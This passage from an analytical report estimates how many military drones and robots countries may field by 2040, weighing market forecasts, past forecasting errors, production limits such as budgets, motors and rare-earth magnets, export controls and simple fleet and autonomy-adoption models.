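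The Navy is also the only service for which Milley's share can be calculated. Its goal of 150 uncrewed vessels alongside 350 crewed ships would make the fleet 30 per cent uncrewed in the 2040s, which is within his range. The plan for 2031 gives 18 per cent. Both figures are shares of hulls, counting a medium uncrewed vessel the same as an aircraft carrier, so a share of tonnage, crew or firepower would be much smaller.

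### Official studies of the battlefield of 2040

In *The Future of the Battlefield*, a paper written to support its 2021 Global Trends report, the US National Intelligence Council expects many more uncrewed ground vehicles, ships and submarines by 2040, at first for jobs such as supply runs, mine clearing and searching for submarines. The council considers it "possible" that weapons that choose their own targets will be in use by then. It also suggests that these weapons could fail in the confusion of combat by shutting down, wandering off or attacking their own side.

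The paper's forecasts have had mixed success. The council put weapons that choose their own targets 20 years away, but the Kargu-2 may already have done this in the disputed Libyan case. The council also suggested that a small state defending its own territory might do just as well with large numbers of small, cheap uncrewed systems as with expensive ones, which is close to what Ukraine did soon afterwards. It did not say how many systems this would take.

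It also explains why such papers avoid numbers. In 1919, it notes, anyone could have predicted that the next great war would involve aircraft, aircraft carriers, tanks and submarines, since all of them existed. It was harder to predict how each country would use them and which would prevail. A fleet count for 2040 depends on how each country will use its drones, because an army that treats them as ammunition will need thousands of times more than one that treats them as aircraft.

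Two student teams at the US Army War College attached probabilities to their forecasts, which makes the forecasts look more precise than they are. Adams, Shuford and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, consider it 71 to 85 per cent likely that by 2040 many important military systems will act under human supervision instead of waiting for a human decision each time. Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, give the same odds that integrating humans and machines will "fundamentally reshape the character of warfare", a claim too vague to check in 2040.

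Adams and colleagues scored each military function for how far it would change, and supply and maintenance moved sharply towards robots and autonomy. They also expect robots to work alongside soldiers in manoeuvre units, limited by battery power. The scores are averages of the team's own judgements, and the team states that its members were not experts in the subject. The scores are better evidence of the order in which robots will take on different jobs than of how many robots there will be.

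### Market reports

*Military Drones Market Size, Share, and Trends*, by the market-research firm MarketsandMarkets, forecasts that militaries worldwide will buy 16,157 drones in 2026 and 26,544 in 2031. Ukraine expects to make about 10 million in 2026, or 27,000 a day. At that rate, it would match the firm's worldwide figure for 2026 in about 14 hours. The Pentagon's orders from the first Gauntlet, at 22,320 drones, also exceed that figure.

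The two figures can both be right only if they cover different kinds of drones, and the prices show that they do. The firm values the 2026 market at $34.85 billion, or about $2.2 million for each of its 16,157 drones. The Pentagon pays about $5,000 for a small attack drone, so the same number of those would cost $81 million, or 0.2 per cent of the market. According to the firm, the biggest sellers are surveillance drones, fixed-wing drones, drones that need a runway and drones that weigh between 151 and 1,200 kilograms. It has a category for lighter drones, but its count must leave out most of the quadcopters in Ukraine.

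The omission is understandable. EUISS (2024), the European Union's security research institute, notes that militaries now treat many one-way attack drones as consumables, much like artillery shells. An analyst counting aircraft purchases would therefore leave these drones out. But it is a mistake to quote the resulting count as the number of military drones in the world.

The report is hard to trust even as a forecast of large aircraft. It projects that the number of drones will grow by 64 per cent in five years while their total value triples, which would require the average price to rise from $2.2 million to $4.1 million. It does not explain why drones would become so much more expensive. The passage on regional growth also has a heading about the "global aircraft seating market", evidently left over from another report.

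Other firms disagree with MarketsandMarkets, and sometimes with themselves.

| Report | Market in 2026 | Forecast | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MarketsandMarkets, military drones | $34.9 billion | $109.2 billion in 2031 | 25.7% |
| Lucintel, drone warfare | About $26 billion (worked out from its growth rate) | $57 billion in 2035 | 9.1% |
| GII Research, military drones | $18.6 billion | $33.0 billion in 2032 | 10.0% |
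| Stratistics, autonomous military drones, lower version | $11.9 billion | $36.8 billion in 2034 | 15.1% |
| Stratistics, autonomous military drones, higher version | $17.5 billion | $48.3 billion in 2034 | 13.5% |

Lucintel's *Drone Warfare Market Report* (2026) implies a market of about $40 billion in 2031, little more than a third of MarketsandMarkets' forecast for that year. Stratistics Market Research Consulting sells two reports that seem to cover the same market and whose titles differ by one letter. *Autonomous Military Drones Market Forecasts to 2034* puts the 2026 market at $11.9 billion, while *Autonomous Military Drone Market Forecasts to 2034* puts it at $17.5 billion, 47 per cent more. The higher figure is 94 per cent of GII Research's figure for military drones of every kind. Since MarketsandMarkets says that remotely piloted drones still dominate, the firms must be defining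 "autonomous", "military drone" or both differently.

These dollar figures also can't be converted directly into a number of drones for 2040. Lucintel's $57 billion would buy about 26,000 aircraft at $2.2 million each, or more than 11 million small drones at $5,000 each. The number depends far more on the split between expensive and cheap drones, which a dollar total doesn't show, than on the size of the market.

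### How earlier forecasts of numbers fared

Several forecasts from the 2010s can now be checked, and they almost completely failed to anticipate cheap drones. Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm, started from an estimate of 10,330 military drones delivered worldwide in 2016 and predicted just over 41,000 for 2025. Jane's predicted more than 63,000 new drones over about ten years, according to Forces News' *World's Militaries 'Ramping Up Use Of Unmanned Vehicles'*.

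| Forecast | What happened | Size of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepwater: 41,000 military drones delivered worldwide in 2025 | Ukraine made 3.5 million to nearly 5 million | 85 to 120 times |
| Jane's: 63,000 new drones worldwide in about ten years from 2016 | Ukraine made about 2.2 million in 2024 alone | 35 times |
| Jane's: Russia buys 48 armed drones by 2028 | Russia launched more than 50,000 Shaheds in 2025 | Over 1,000 times |
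| Jane's: drone market reaches $10 billion by 2024 | A later estimate for 2024 is $13.7 billion | 1.4 times |

Jane's forecast of the market's value, in the last row, came fairly close to the figure that GII Research later gave for 2024. Defense News' *Experts* (2015) reported the forecast. This is a weak test, since it checks one market estimate against another, but it fits the idea that analysts in the 2010s had a fair sense of how many conventional military drones governments would buy. Deepwater's forecast works out at about $51,000 per drone, and the Jane's forecast of 63,000 drones and $82 billion in sales at about $1.3 million. Neither allowed for single-use weapons that cost less than a used car, which may be why the forecasts went wrong.

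The forecasts were not obviously wrong at the time. A 2019 survey of 101 countries confirmed about 21,000 military drones in service and put the true number at probably more than 30,000, according to AIAA's *Study Shows More Countries Operating Military UAVs* (2019). Compared with that stock, a forecast of 63,000 new drones in a decade would have seemed ample. Drone numbers outgrew the forecasts only later, with the war in Ukraine.

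An earlier jump also came in wartime, when the US military's fleet of uncrewed aircraft grew more than a hundredfold during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a good reason to distrust any forecast that applies steady percentage growth to 2040, as the market reports do for their shorter periods. A country's production in the 2030s could change by a factor of ten or more within a few years, depending on whether it is at war or expects to be.

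Forecasts for ground and marine robots are harder to score because there is no reliable world count to compare them with. Deepwater predicted 5,900 ground robots and 330 marine ones for 2025, and IHS Jane's predicted 30,000 ground robots between 2016 and 2025, mostly to replace old ones. The evidence of underestimation therefore applies only to small aircraft and one-way attack drones, and multiplying a forecast of robot tanks or drone ships by 100 to correct for it would be rash.

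### Why forecasts of technology did better

Forecasters have a much better record at predicting what machines will be able to do. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020. The predictions came from five sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and ten senior US Army scientists scored each from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, command and electronic warfare scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Three of the five sources included predictions of armed drone swarms able to destroy many ground targets.

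The test was fairly generous, since a prediction counted as true if the technology had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. Six of the eight scientists who scored the prediction that "a tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned" gave it full marks, although no army had replaced its tanks with uncrewed ones. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how many weapons were in service, because armies often do not field a new weapon until they need it, and they wanted to judge the technology apart from the politics. They contrast their result with a 2013 study in which forecasts also had to get the date roughly right, and only 14 per cent of those looking more than ten years ahead succeeded.

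They also did not score what forecasters failed to predict, which they call perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. This limitation is decisive for fleet numbers, because forecasters in the 2010s erred less in their predictions about Reapers than in failing to predict FPV drones. A method that scores only the predictions people made would have rated them well. A forecast for 2040 could likewise omit a kind of machine that nobody yet includes.

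### Have forecasters overestimated the replacement of soldiers?

The evidence that forecasters expected too many robot soldiers is much weaker than the evidence that they expected too few cheap drones, mainly because the robot-soldier forecasts are vague or not yet due.

Cone told an Army aviation symposium that a brigade combat team could shrink from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000, with robots and drones filling the gap. SlashGear's headline, *U.S. Army expects to replace a quarter of soldiers with robots*, presented this as an expectation, but the article reports that Cone thought it would take scientific breakthroughs that had not yet happened. His date was 2030 to 2040, so he could still be right.

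In the 2010s Western analysts often cited a Russian plan to make 30 per cent of the country's combat power robotic, by 2025 in some versions and by 2030 in others. The target is too vague to count as a failed or successful forecast, because the result depends on how combat power is measured. Robots almost certainly do far less than 30 per cent of Russian soldiers' jobs, but drones may already do more than 30 per cent of the damage Russia inflicts on the enemy.

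Ukraine shows that using a huge number of drones need not reduce the number of people. A person still flies nearly every drone there. Drones have taken over some of the work of artillery and scouts, but they have also created jobs for pilots, technicians and workshop staff. Even the all-uncrewed attack near Kharkiv had people steering its ground vehicles remotely. Cone's smaller brigade would need each operator to control more machines, and adding drones will not achieve that by itself.

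## What limits production

A country can build only as many drones in a year as it can pay for, assemble and find parts for. Each of these sets a ceiling, and annual production cannot exceed the lowest one:

annual production = the smallest of (budget ÷ unit cost), factory capacity, and (supply of the scarcest part ÷ number of that part per drone)

Ukraine's FPV drones show how money, factory capacity and parts can each limit production. The country's purchasing agency signed contracts for about $8 billion of drones of all types in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). Suppose it spends $16 billion over the full year and 30 per cent of that, or $4.8 billion, goes to FPV drones. Savchii and Schönborn (2026), in *Ukraine’s Defense Tech Industry*, put the average price at $500, or $1,000 with a thermal camera. If half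 the drones have one, the money buys 6.4 million drones at an average of $750 each. Factories could make more than 8 million, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Each drone needs four motors, so if suppliers can deliver 30 million motors, factories can equip 7.5 million drones. In this example, money is the tightest limit and would hold production to 6.4 million drones.

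That is close to the six to seven million FPV drones that Travis Metz of the Pentagon expected Ukraine to make in 2026, according to a July report by Stone (2026), *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*. The match proves little, because the 30 per cent share and the motor supply are assumptions. The case is more useful for showing how output changes when a limit changes. Savchii and Schönborn estimate that only 12 per cent of the motors in Ukrainian drones come from Ukraine. If the foreign motors stopped arriving, the supply would fall from 30 million to 3.6 million, enough for 900,000 drones, and doubling the budget would not increase that number.

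The limits also affect one another. A shortage of parts raises their price, so a given budget buys fewer drones. *Drones*, a RUSI research paper (Tollast, 2025), cites reports that component prices had tripled by early 2024. Slow deliveries also add to costs. Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone maker BlueBird Tech, told Koval (2026), in an interview for *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production*, that Chinese parts can take six months to arrive. Manufacturers pay in advance, partly with private loans at 2 to 7 per cent a month. Over six months, compound interest at those rates adds 13 to 50 per cent to the amount borrowed.

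### Unit costs

The United States pays about ten times as much as Ukraine for a small attack drone. There seems to be no public price for a Chinese military one, but China's civilian drones and parts cost far less than their American equivalents.

| Item | Ukraine | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPV attack drone | $300–500 | No public price | About $5,000 |
| Scouting quadcopter with thermal camera, 2022 | No comparable price | About $5,000 | $14,800 |
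| Flight controller and speed controller | No comparable price | $70 | $180 or more |
| Ground robot | $20,000–30,000 | No public price | $300,000–600,000 (Western average) |

The Ukrainian prices and the Western price for ground robots come from Savchii and Schönborn, except for the lower FPV figure, which comes from Just Security. The prices for quadcopters and controllers come from Tollast.

Part of the gap comes from what each price includes. Tollast warns that figures for FPV production costs often leave out labour, the explosive, the pilot's goggles and the ground controls. The US Army, by contrast, budgeted $34,846 for a set of six drones with a controller and goggles, or about $5,800 per drone.

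Chinese parts explain less than half of the price gap. BlueBird's 10-inch drone sells for about $360, some $4,600 below the American price. Controllers that meet American rules add about $110. *Factories First* (Feldmann and Keselman, 2025) estimates that the United States could make motors for about $30 each, so a set of four would add at most $120. Better cameras and radios could add several hundred dollars, but most of the gap must have other causes. Zarubin blames Western profit margins of 100 to 500 per cent, along with slow development and licensing. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Ukraine does cap manufacturers' profit at 25 per cent, according to LB.ua's *How is a drone's price calculated?* (2026). The Marine Corps' order from Neros also worked out at about $2,100 per drone, so at least one American company can charge much less than $5,000.

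The same budget buys far fewer long-range drones than short-range ones. LB.ua gives a price of $55,000 to $75,000 for the FP-1, which Ukraine uses to strike deep inside Russia. The $4.8 billion in the worked case would buy 64,000 to 87,000 FP-1s instead of 6.4 million FPV drones.

### The learning curve

Unit cost usually falls as manufacturers gain experience. A learning curve expresses this as a fixed percentage fall each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles:

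unit cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a drone that costs $5,000 once its makers have built 30,000 would cost $4,000 after 60,000, $3,200 after 120,000 and $2,560 after 240,000.

The Pentagon's original plan relied on roughly this rate. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the price would drop from $5,000 to $2,300 over a programme of about 340,000 drones. Going from 30,000 to 340,000 takes 3.5 doublings, so the price would have to fall by 20 per cent with each doubling. The Department of War has since raised its target price to about $3,000, which would require a 16 per cent cut per doubling if orders reach 240,000.

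So far the price does not appear to have fallen. Pentagon testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee put the first 30,000 drones at about $150 million, or $5,000 each, and the average over the first two rounds is the same. If the price had fallen 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, it would have reached about $3,500 by the end of the second round. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the newer drones fly farther and cannot use Chinese motors.

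Ukraine's experience is similar. On Savchii and Schönborn's figures, its cumulative drone output grew about elevenfold over 2024 and 2025. If each doubling had cut the price by 20 per cent, the price would have fallen by more than half. Yet Tollast says some FPV drones cost under $500 after Chinese parts flooded the market, and the average was still $500 in early 2026. Zarubin says that two years of growth have not made his company's drones cheaper. One reason is that the threat of Russian attack forces manufacturers to spread production over dozens of workshops with 30 to 50 workers each.

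A projection to 2040 should tie any fall in price to cumulative output rather than to the passage of time. A country that steadily makes a million drones a year doubles its cumulative output in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

### The scarce components

China's strongest position is in magnets. Drone motors need small, powerful magnets made from iron, boron and the rare-earth metal neodymium. Andreas Urbanski's RUSI commentary puts China's share of the magnets in drone motors at 90 to 98 per cent. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives about 90 per cent for sintered magnets in general. S&P Global's *Drones emerge as the fastest-growing REE demand segment* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of 94 per cent for permanent magnets.

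Small drones need little magnet material. CSIS estimates that each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, or 20 to 60 grams for a quadcopter, so ten million quadcopters would need 200 to 600 tonnes. Tollast expected European factories to make 2,000 tonnes in 2025, enough for at least 33 million quadcopters, but car makers get the first deliveries. One of his interviewees said non-Chinese magnets cost ten times as much as Chinese ones. Western drone makers could probably get enough magnets in an emergency if governments gave them priority over car makers and paid the difference in price. They would still depend on China for much of the raw material, because it refines 91 per cent of the world's rare earths.

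Drone motors are easy to make by hand, but making tens of thousands of identical ones is hard. Chinese factories have 30 years of practice at this, the head of the American company Unusual Machines told Tollast. Savchii and Schönborn think Ukraine could raise the share of Ukrainian-made motors in its drones from 12 to 50 per cent within a year. The US Army opened a motor production line in Pennsylvania on 30 June 2026, and the Department of War reported that two of the first motors made there went into a drone for a competition.

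An article in Lawfare, however, describes motors and batteries as commodity products that many companies sell, which is true for buyers who can use Chinese suppliers. Batteries are also a problem for buyers who can't, because China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 per cent of the graphite for battery anodes, according to CSIS.

For sensors and chips, too, Chinese parts are cheap and substitutes are expensive. Thermal cameras need germanium lenses, and China restricts germanium exports. Only 14 per cent of the thermal cameras in Ukrainian drones are Ukrainian. One domestic model, the Kurbas-256, has a resolution of 256 by 192 pixels, below the 640 by 512 that experts consider the minimum for good quality.

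The chips in a flight controller, which turns radio signals into commands for the motors, are mostly older types that many countries can make. But a Taiwanese factory for such chips costs 20 per cent more to run than a Chinese one, and Taiwanese companies have paid up to ten times the Chinese price for video transmission chips. In a 2024 American survey that Tollast cites, 44 per cent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories. Drones that recognise targets also need a more powerful computer on board, so a shortage of advanced chips could reduce the share of drones that are autonomous without reducing the total number.

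### Export controls and bans

China has restricted supplies to drone makers in several ways. It withheld batteries from the American company Skydio in December 2024, and RUSI (2026) counts three later waves of controls on rare earths, in April 2025, October 2025 and then against Japan. Chinese magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025 but recovered to 5,952 tonnes in December, after Beijing paused the October controls for a year. In June 2026 China put the American drone maker Red Cat on its export control list, though McNabb (2026) thought the listing might have little immediate effect.

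Ukraine's output has grown despite these measures. Ukrainian companies buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in Europe and the United States, which is slower and more expensive, and they compete with Russia for the same goods. Some Ukrainians said sellers had accepted their offer for fibre-optic cable and then sold it to a higher Russian bidder. Russia has easier access to Chinese goods. In the first half of 2024, China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million, 72 times the value of Ukraine's direct purchases.

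American rules have probably slowed American production more than Chinese ones have. A 2019 law bars the military from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras and some other parts, but the list Tollast quotes omits motors and batteries. Metz told Stone that "the vast majority" of the drones in the first Gauntlet probably had Chinese motors. Even so, a shortage of compliant parts probably caused the late deliveries that Roblin described. From the second Gauntlet onwards, the Pentagon also bans Chinese motors and battery packs. The order of 60,000 drones is nearly three times the size of the first and must meet this stricter rule, so it could well arrive late.

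The US government is trying to expand drone production capacity. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* reports that the Pentagon has offered PDW, an American drone company, $820 million in conditional backing to expand its production of parts. WRTV's *US seeks Chinese rare earth guarantees to fuel American drone dominance* reports that the government has also quietly offered to extend waivers on its ban on Chinese consumer drones in return for magnets and minerals.

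### Could China make a billion armed drones a year?

The estimate that Urbanski repeats without a source appears to come from Feldmann and Keselman, a manufacturing entrepreneur and an MIT lecturer. In July 2025 they wrote on the defence website War on the Rocks that China's civilian manufacturers could retool for that output in under a year without slowing the rest of the economy. By their own calculation, this would take less than 1 per cent of China's assembly capacity, less than 5 per cent of its battery output and a fraction of its circuit-board capacity, but they do not show the Chinese figures behind these percentages.

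The article gives enough detail about the United States to test the idea. The table adds magnet weights from CSIS, Ukrainian prices and an assumed half a kilogram of explosive per drone.

| Input | Per drone | For a billion drones | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batteries | 250 watt-hours | 0.25 terawatt-hours | About a third of projected US capacity for 2026 |
| Motors | 4 | 4 billion | No published figure for Chinese capacity |
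| Magnets | 20–60 grams | 20,000–60,000 tonnes | 3 to 10 months of Chinese exports at the December 2025 rate |
| Explosive | 0.5 kilograms | 500,000 tonnes | No public figure for Chinese supply |
| Money | $360–500 | $360–500 billion | 7 to 9 times the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request |

Assembly is the smallest constraint on production. Feldmann and Keselman count about ten parts in a drone and 300 billion parts a year in American car production. By those figures, a billion drones would require 3.3 per cent as much assembly work as the cars, not the 1 per cent they state, but either figure is small.

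The claim that 0.25 terawatt-hours of batteries would be less than 5 per cent of Chinese output is harder to accept, because China would have to make more than 5 terawatt-hours a year, over six times the projected American capacity. Drones also need light cells that discharge quickly, which a factory for car batteries may not be able to make without changes.

Building a billion drones would probably disrupt the rest of the economy, because they would need at least two and a half times as much magnet material as the whole drone sector used in 2025. S&P Global puts that year's use at 3,000 to 8,000 tonnes. China could still get enough by cutting magnet exports or supplies to its own car makers.

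Feldmann and Keselman's biggest omission is explosives, without which the factories' billion quadcopters would be unarmed. An armed drone also needs a detonator and, unless it is autonomous, a trained pilot.

The claim is best read as a rough upper limit on airframes and electronics, and it comes from writers who were arguing for a $25–30 billion American drone programme. Even so, Chinese civilian technology converts easily to military use. Ukraine's heavy bomber drones grew out of agricultural ones with Chinese motors, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a small Chinese company that offers a target-recognition module for 10-inch attack quadcopters. Tollast also cites a report that China ordered a million small drones for delivery by 2026. That number is far from certain, but it is a more realistic guide to Chinese plans than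 a billion.

### Robot workers as a reserve army

Some governments want machines because they expect to run short of people. Urbanski writes that China will lose 250 million people and at least a quarter of its workforce by 2050, that Russia has suffered about 1.4 million dead and wounded, and that Germany struggles to find volunteers for its target of 260,000 soldiers. This motive is credible for Russia and Germany, but China would still have far more workers than its army needs, so the shortage there would mainly affect factories.

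If those factories fill up with general-purpose robots, the robots could become a military resource, according to *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) by RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological disruption. A humanoid robot learns a new job through a software update, so one that stocks shelves today could guard a perimeter or carry ammunition tomorrow. An economy that runs on millions or tens of millions of robots would therefore have a reserve larger than any human army, without needing recruitment or basic training. Robots could also build more robots, and a government might be more willing to go to war if it did not have to risk its citizens' lives.

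RethinkX cites no forecast for those numbers, but banks have published some that are just as ambitious. Fedasiuk (2025) writes in *Beijing’s “Robot Army” Isn’t Science Fiction. It’s Already Here* that banks and market researchers foresee hundreds of millions of humanoid robots and a $7 trillion market by 2050. *RFI Response*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $5 trillion for 2050 and a Goldman Sachs forecast of $38 billion for 2035. Goldman's $38 billion would buy 2.4 million robots at $16,000, the price of the Chinese company Unitree's G1, or 760,000 at $50,000. Tens of millions of humanoid robots are therefore unlikely before the late 2030s, even if Goldman is right.

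CSET calls such forecasts speculative because they assume large improvements in cost and reliability. It cites the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which planned in 2011 to have a million factory robots by 2014 but had only 40,000 by 2016. Humanoid sales are also still low. Unitree and AgiBot led the market in 2025 with sales of a little over 5,000 each, according to Urbanski.

RethinkX concedes that a worker robot would need weapons, hardening and secure communications before it could fight. Adding a weapon may be the easiest part. The US Marine Corps has tested a four-legged robot with an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China showed one with a rifle at an exercise in 2024. Urbanski expects the machines that fight to be four-legged robots, aircraft and boats, and most military robots to scout, clear mines or haul supplies. A reserve of humanoid warehouse robots would be suited mainly to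 hauling supplies.

Hardening machines for military use raises their price. The $14,800 American quadcopter, which met military standards for shock, water and extreme temperatures, cost about three times as much as the Chinese civilian model, though stronger encryption and other features account for some of the difference. Humanoids would also need to recharge, and a battlefield usually lacks the charging points found in a warehouse.

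In Ukraine, civilian drones from the Chinese company DJI broadcast an identification signal that Russian forces could use to locate the Ukrainian operators, until Ukrainians modified the software. A country that imported millions of robots would face a similar risk on a larger scale, because the manufacturer might be able to disable them through an update.

Reliability is the most serious objection today. Urbanski cites a Stanford finding that AI robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. This could change a great deal by 2040, but even with better software, robots sent to the front could not do their usual work. If they run the economy, the factories that supply the front would shut down.

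The argument is stronger when applied to the factories that make civilian robots. Urbanski notes that these robots and military machines may use the same motors, batteries and sensors. A country with a large robot industry could therefore divert parts and production lines to drones, which would raise two of its three production limits even if it used none of its worker robots in war.

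## From production to a fleet: how a projection to 2040 is built

Production figures alone do not give the size of a fleet, because drones also leave it. The simplest model updates the stock once a year:

N(t+1) = (1 − d)N(t) + P(t)

Here N(t) is the number of usable drones at the start of year t, and P(t) is the number delivered during the year. The retirement rate, d, is the share of N(t) that the military uses up, loses or discards as obsolete.

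Suppose a country starts with no drones, receives a million a year and retires half its stock every year. It has 1 million after one year, 1.5 million after two and 1.75 million after three. The stock levels off at 2 million, when a million drones leave and a million arrive each year. With steady production, the stock always settles at P/d. Keeping 2 million drones therefore means buying a million a year indefinitely, which would cost $5 billion a year at the price the Pentagon now pays.

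In a war, drone use depends on the fighting, not on the size of the stock. Ukraine launched about 10,000 drones a day in 2025, compared with 10,000 a month in 2023, according to Airforce Technology. At the 2025 rate, the country with 2 million drones would use 3.65 million a year. Its factories would replace about 2,700 a day, so the stock would shrink by 7,300 a day and run out in about nine months if production did not rise.

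The yearly model also fails when drones go from the factory to the front within weeks. In wartime, it is better to estimate the stock by multiplying the production rate by the average time a drone spends in stock. If a country makes 10 million drones a year and each spends three months in stock, it holds 2.5 million at any one time.

The size of today's stock has almost no effect on the projection for 2040. If half the drones leave the stock each year, only about one in 16,000 of those held at the end of 2026 will remain at the end of 2040. This helps because the few public figures for today's stock are doubtful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recently put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, according to the Hindustan Times (*U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*). The Pentagon had ordered only 90,000 through the Drone Dominance Program,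 so he may have included scouting drones, drones on order or both.

### Growth in production

The growth rate matters far more. WHQR's *As small attack drones become vital in warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to be able to buy 300,000 small attack drones in 2027. If American factories make that many in 2027 and output grows by 20 per cent a year, they will make about 3.2 million in 2040. At 40 per cent a year, they will make about 24 million, more than seven times as many.

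Ukraine shows that much faster growth is possible for a while. Cat Buchatskiy, an analyst at the Ukrainian research group Snake Island, says in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026) that the country went from about 3,000 drones in February 2022 to 4 million FPV drones. The 3,000 could be a monthly or a yearly figure, so output grew between threefold and sixfold a year over about four years. In October 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry reported that its purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents this as growth in production, but the agency is only one buyer, and a rise to 3.7 times is an increase of 270 per cent. No country could sustain 3.7-fold yearly growth until 2040, because output would multiply 24 million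 times in 13 years.

There are some reasons to expect growth to continue, though at a lower rate. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, cites Jevons's paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who found that more efficient steam engines increased demand for coal. Cheaper drones likewise attract new users and uses, so an army may spend more on them as the price falls. Metz told Stone that going from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than expanding further, because the first orders pay for building the industry.

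But the cost makes growth of 40 per cent a year until 2040 hard to imagine without a war or a prolonged fear of one. At $5,000 each, 24 million American drones would cost $119 billion a year. At $2,000, the price WHQR says the Pentagon hopes to get below, they would still cost $48 billion a year, close to the entire $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare in 2027. In Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says*, Trent Emeneker, a former official at the Defense Innovation Unit, says that neither budgets nor congressional approvals match the demand for drones that the Pentagon has already announced.

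Growth may also come in sudden jumps, as it did in earlier wars. Suppose American output stays at 300,000 drones a year until the end of 2037, when a crisis raises it to 3.2 million a year. With half the stock retired each year, the United States would have 5.7 million drones at the end of 2040, close to the 5.5 million it would have under steady growth of 20 per cent. At the end of 2037, however, it would have only 600,000, compared with 3.2 million under steady growth. A forecast that assumed steady growth could therefore be about right for 2040 but about five times too high for 2037, when the crisis began.

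### War, peace and shelf life

War raises production and uses up the stock at the same time. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said the country's uncrewed systems flew nearly 357,000 combat missions in April 2026, or 11,900 a day, as the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET reported in *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. Not every mission destroys a drone, but even reusable drones rarely complete more than several missions before something disables them. That assessment comes from Xen and Creedican's essay *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, co-written by an American veteran who has fought alongside Ukrainian forces.

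In peacetime, the stock a country wants depends on how close it thinks war is. Airforce Technology contrasts Britain, which gave Ukraine 10,000 drones in 2024 and planned to send 100,000 in 2025, with Poland, which borders Russia and Belarus. Poland is buying 10,000 Warmate attack drones, a day's supply at Ukraine's 2025 rate of use, partly to deter those two neighbours.

Even unused drones lose their value. According to Airforce Technology, improvements in defences can make the best designs in Ukraine redundant within a few weeks. Davis calls the cause the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. Each side counters the other's latest weapons, so both need new ones to avoid falling behind. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six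 a day, according to UA.News. That total covers all kinds of equipment, but it gives an idea of how quickly designs change.

A shelf life of a few weeks does not necessarily make a retirement rate of 50 per cent a year too low. A drone whose radio no longer gets through Russian jamming may still work against another enemy or in training, and an army can replace the part that has gone out of date. If armies had to discard whole drones every few weeks, they could not build up a useful stock. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian guidance software that comes on a small chip, sometimes with its own camera, and fits many kinds of drone. With modules like these, an airframe could remain useful for years while its electronics change several times.

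The bigger problem with a steady rate is that drones of the same design become obsolete together. If a million of them use the same radio and an enemy learns to jam it, they may all fail in the same week. The owner might not find out until a war starts, and until then the model would count a million drones that would not have worked in combat.

If small drones keep changing quickly, an army could keep few of them and invest in factories that can expand quickly. Airforce Technology notes that analysts once gave this pace of change as the reason for the lack of American mass-production contracts. A country with such factories could have a small stock in 2040 and still produce millions of drones within a year, so its stock would be a poor measure of its strength.

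### The autonomy share and AI progress

The model multiplies the stock of drones by the autonomy share to estimate how many will be autonomous, meaning able to find and strike a target without constant human steering. A reasonable starting value is 0.5 per cent in 2026, the top of the range implied by Petraeus and Flanagan's estimate. CSIS gives the same ratio for 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 "AI-enhanced" drones and built nearly 2 million drones in total. However, many of those 10,000 probably had only simpler functions such as navigation.

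New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few buyers adopt them at first, then adoption speeds up as the price falls and doubts fade, and finally it slows because nearly everybody who wants the technology has it. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

share in year t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The midpoint, m, is the year in which the share reaches 50 per cent, and k sets how steep the curve is. The table shows three curves that all start at 0.5 per cent in 2026.

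| Midpoint | k | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 | Share in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2034 | 0.66 | 7% | 66% | 98% |
| 2040 | 0.38 | 2% | 13% | 50% |
| 2050 | 0.22 | 1% | 4% | 10% |

All three shares are still below 10 per cent in 2030, so a low share in that year would not prove that autonomy will spread slowly.

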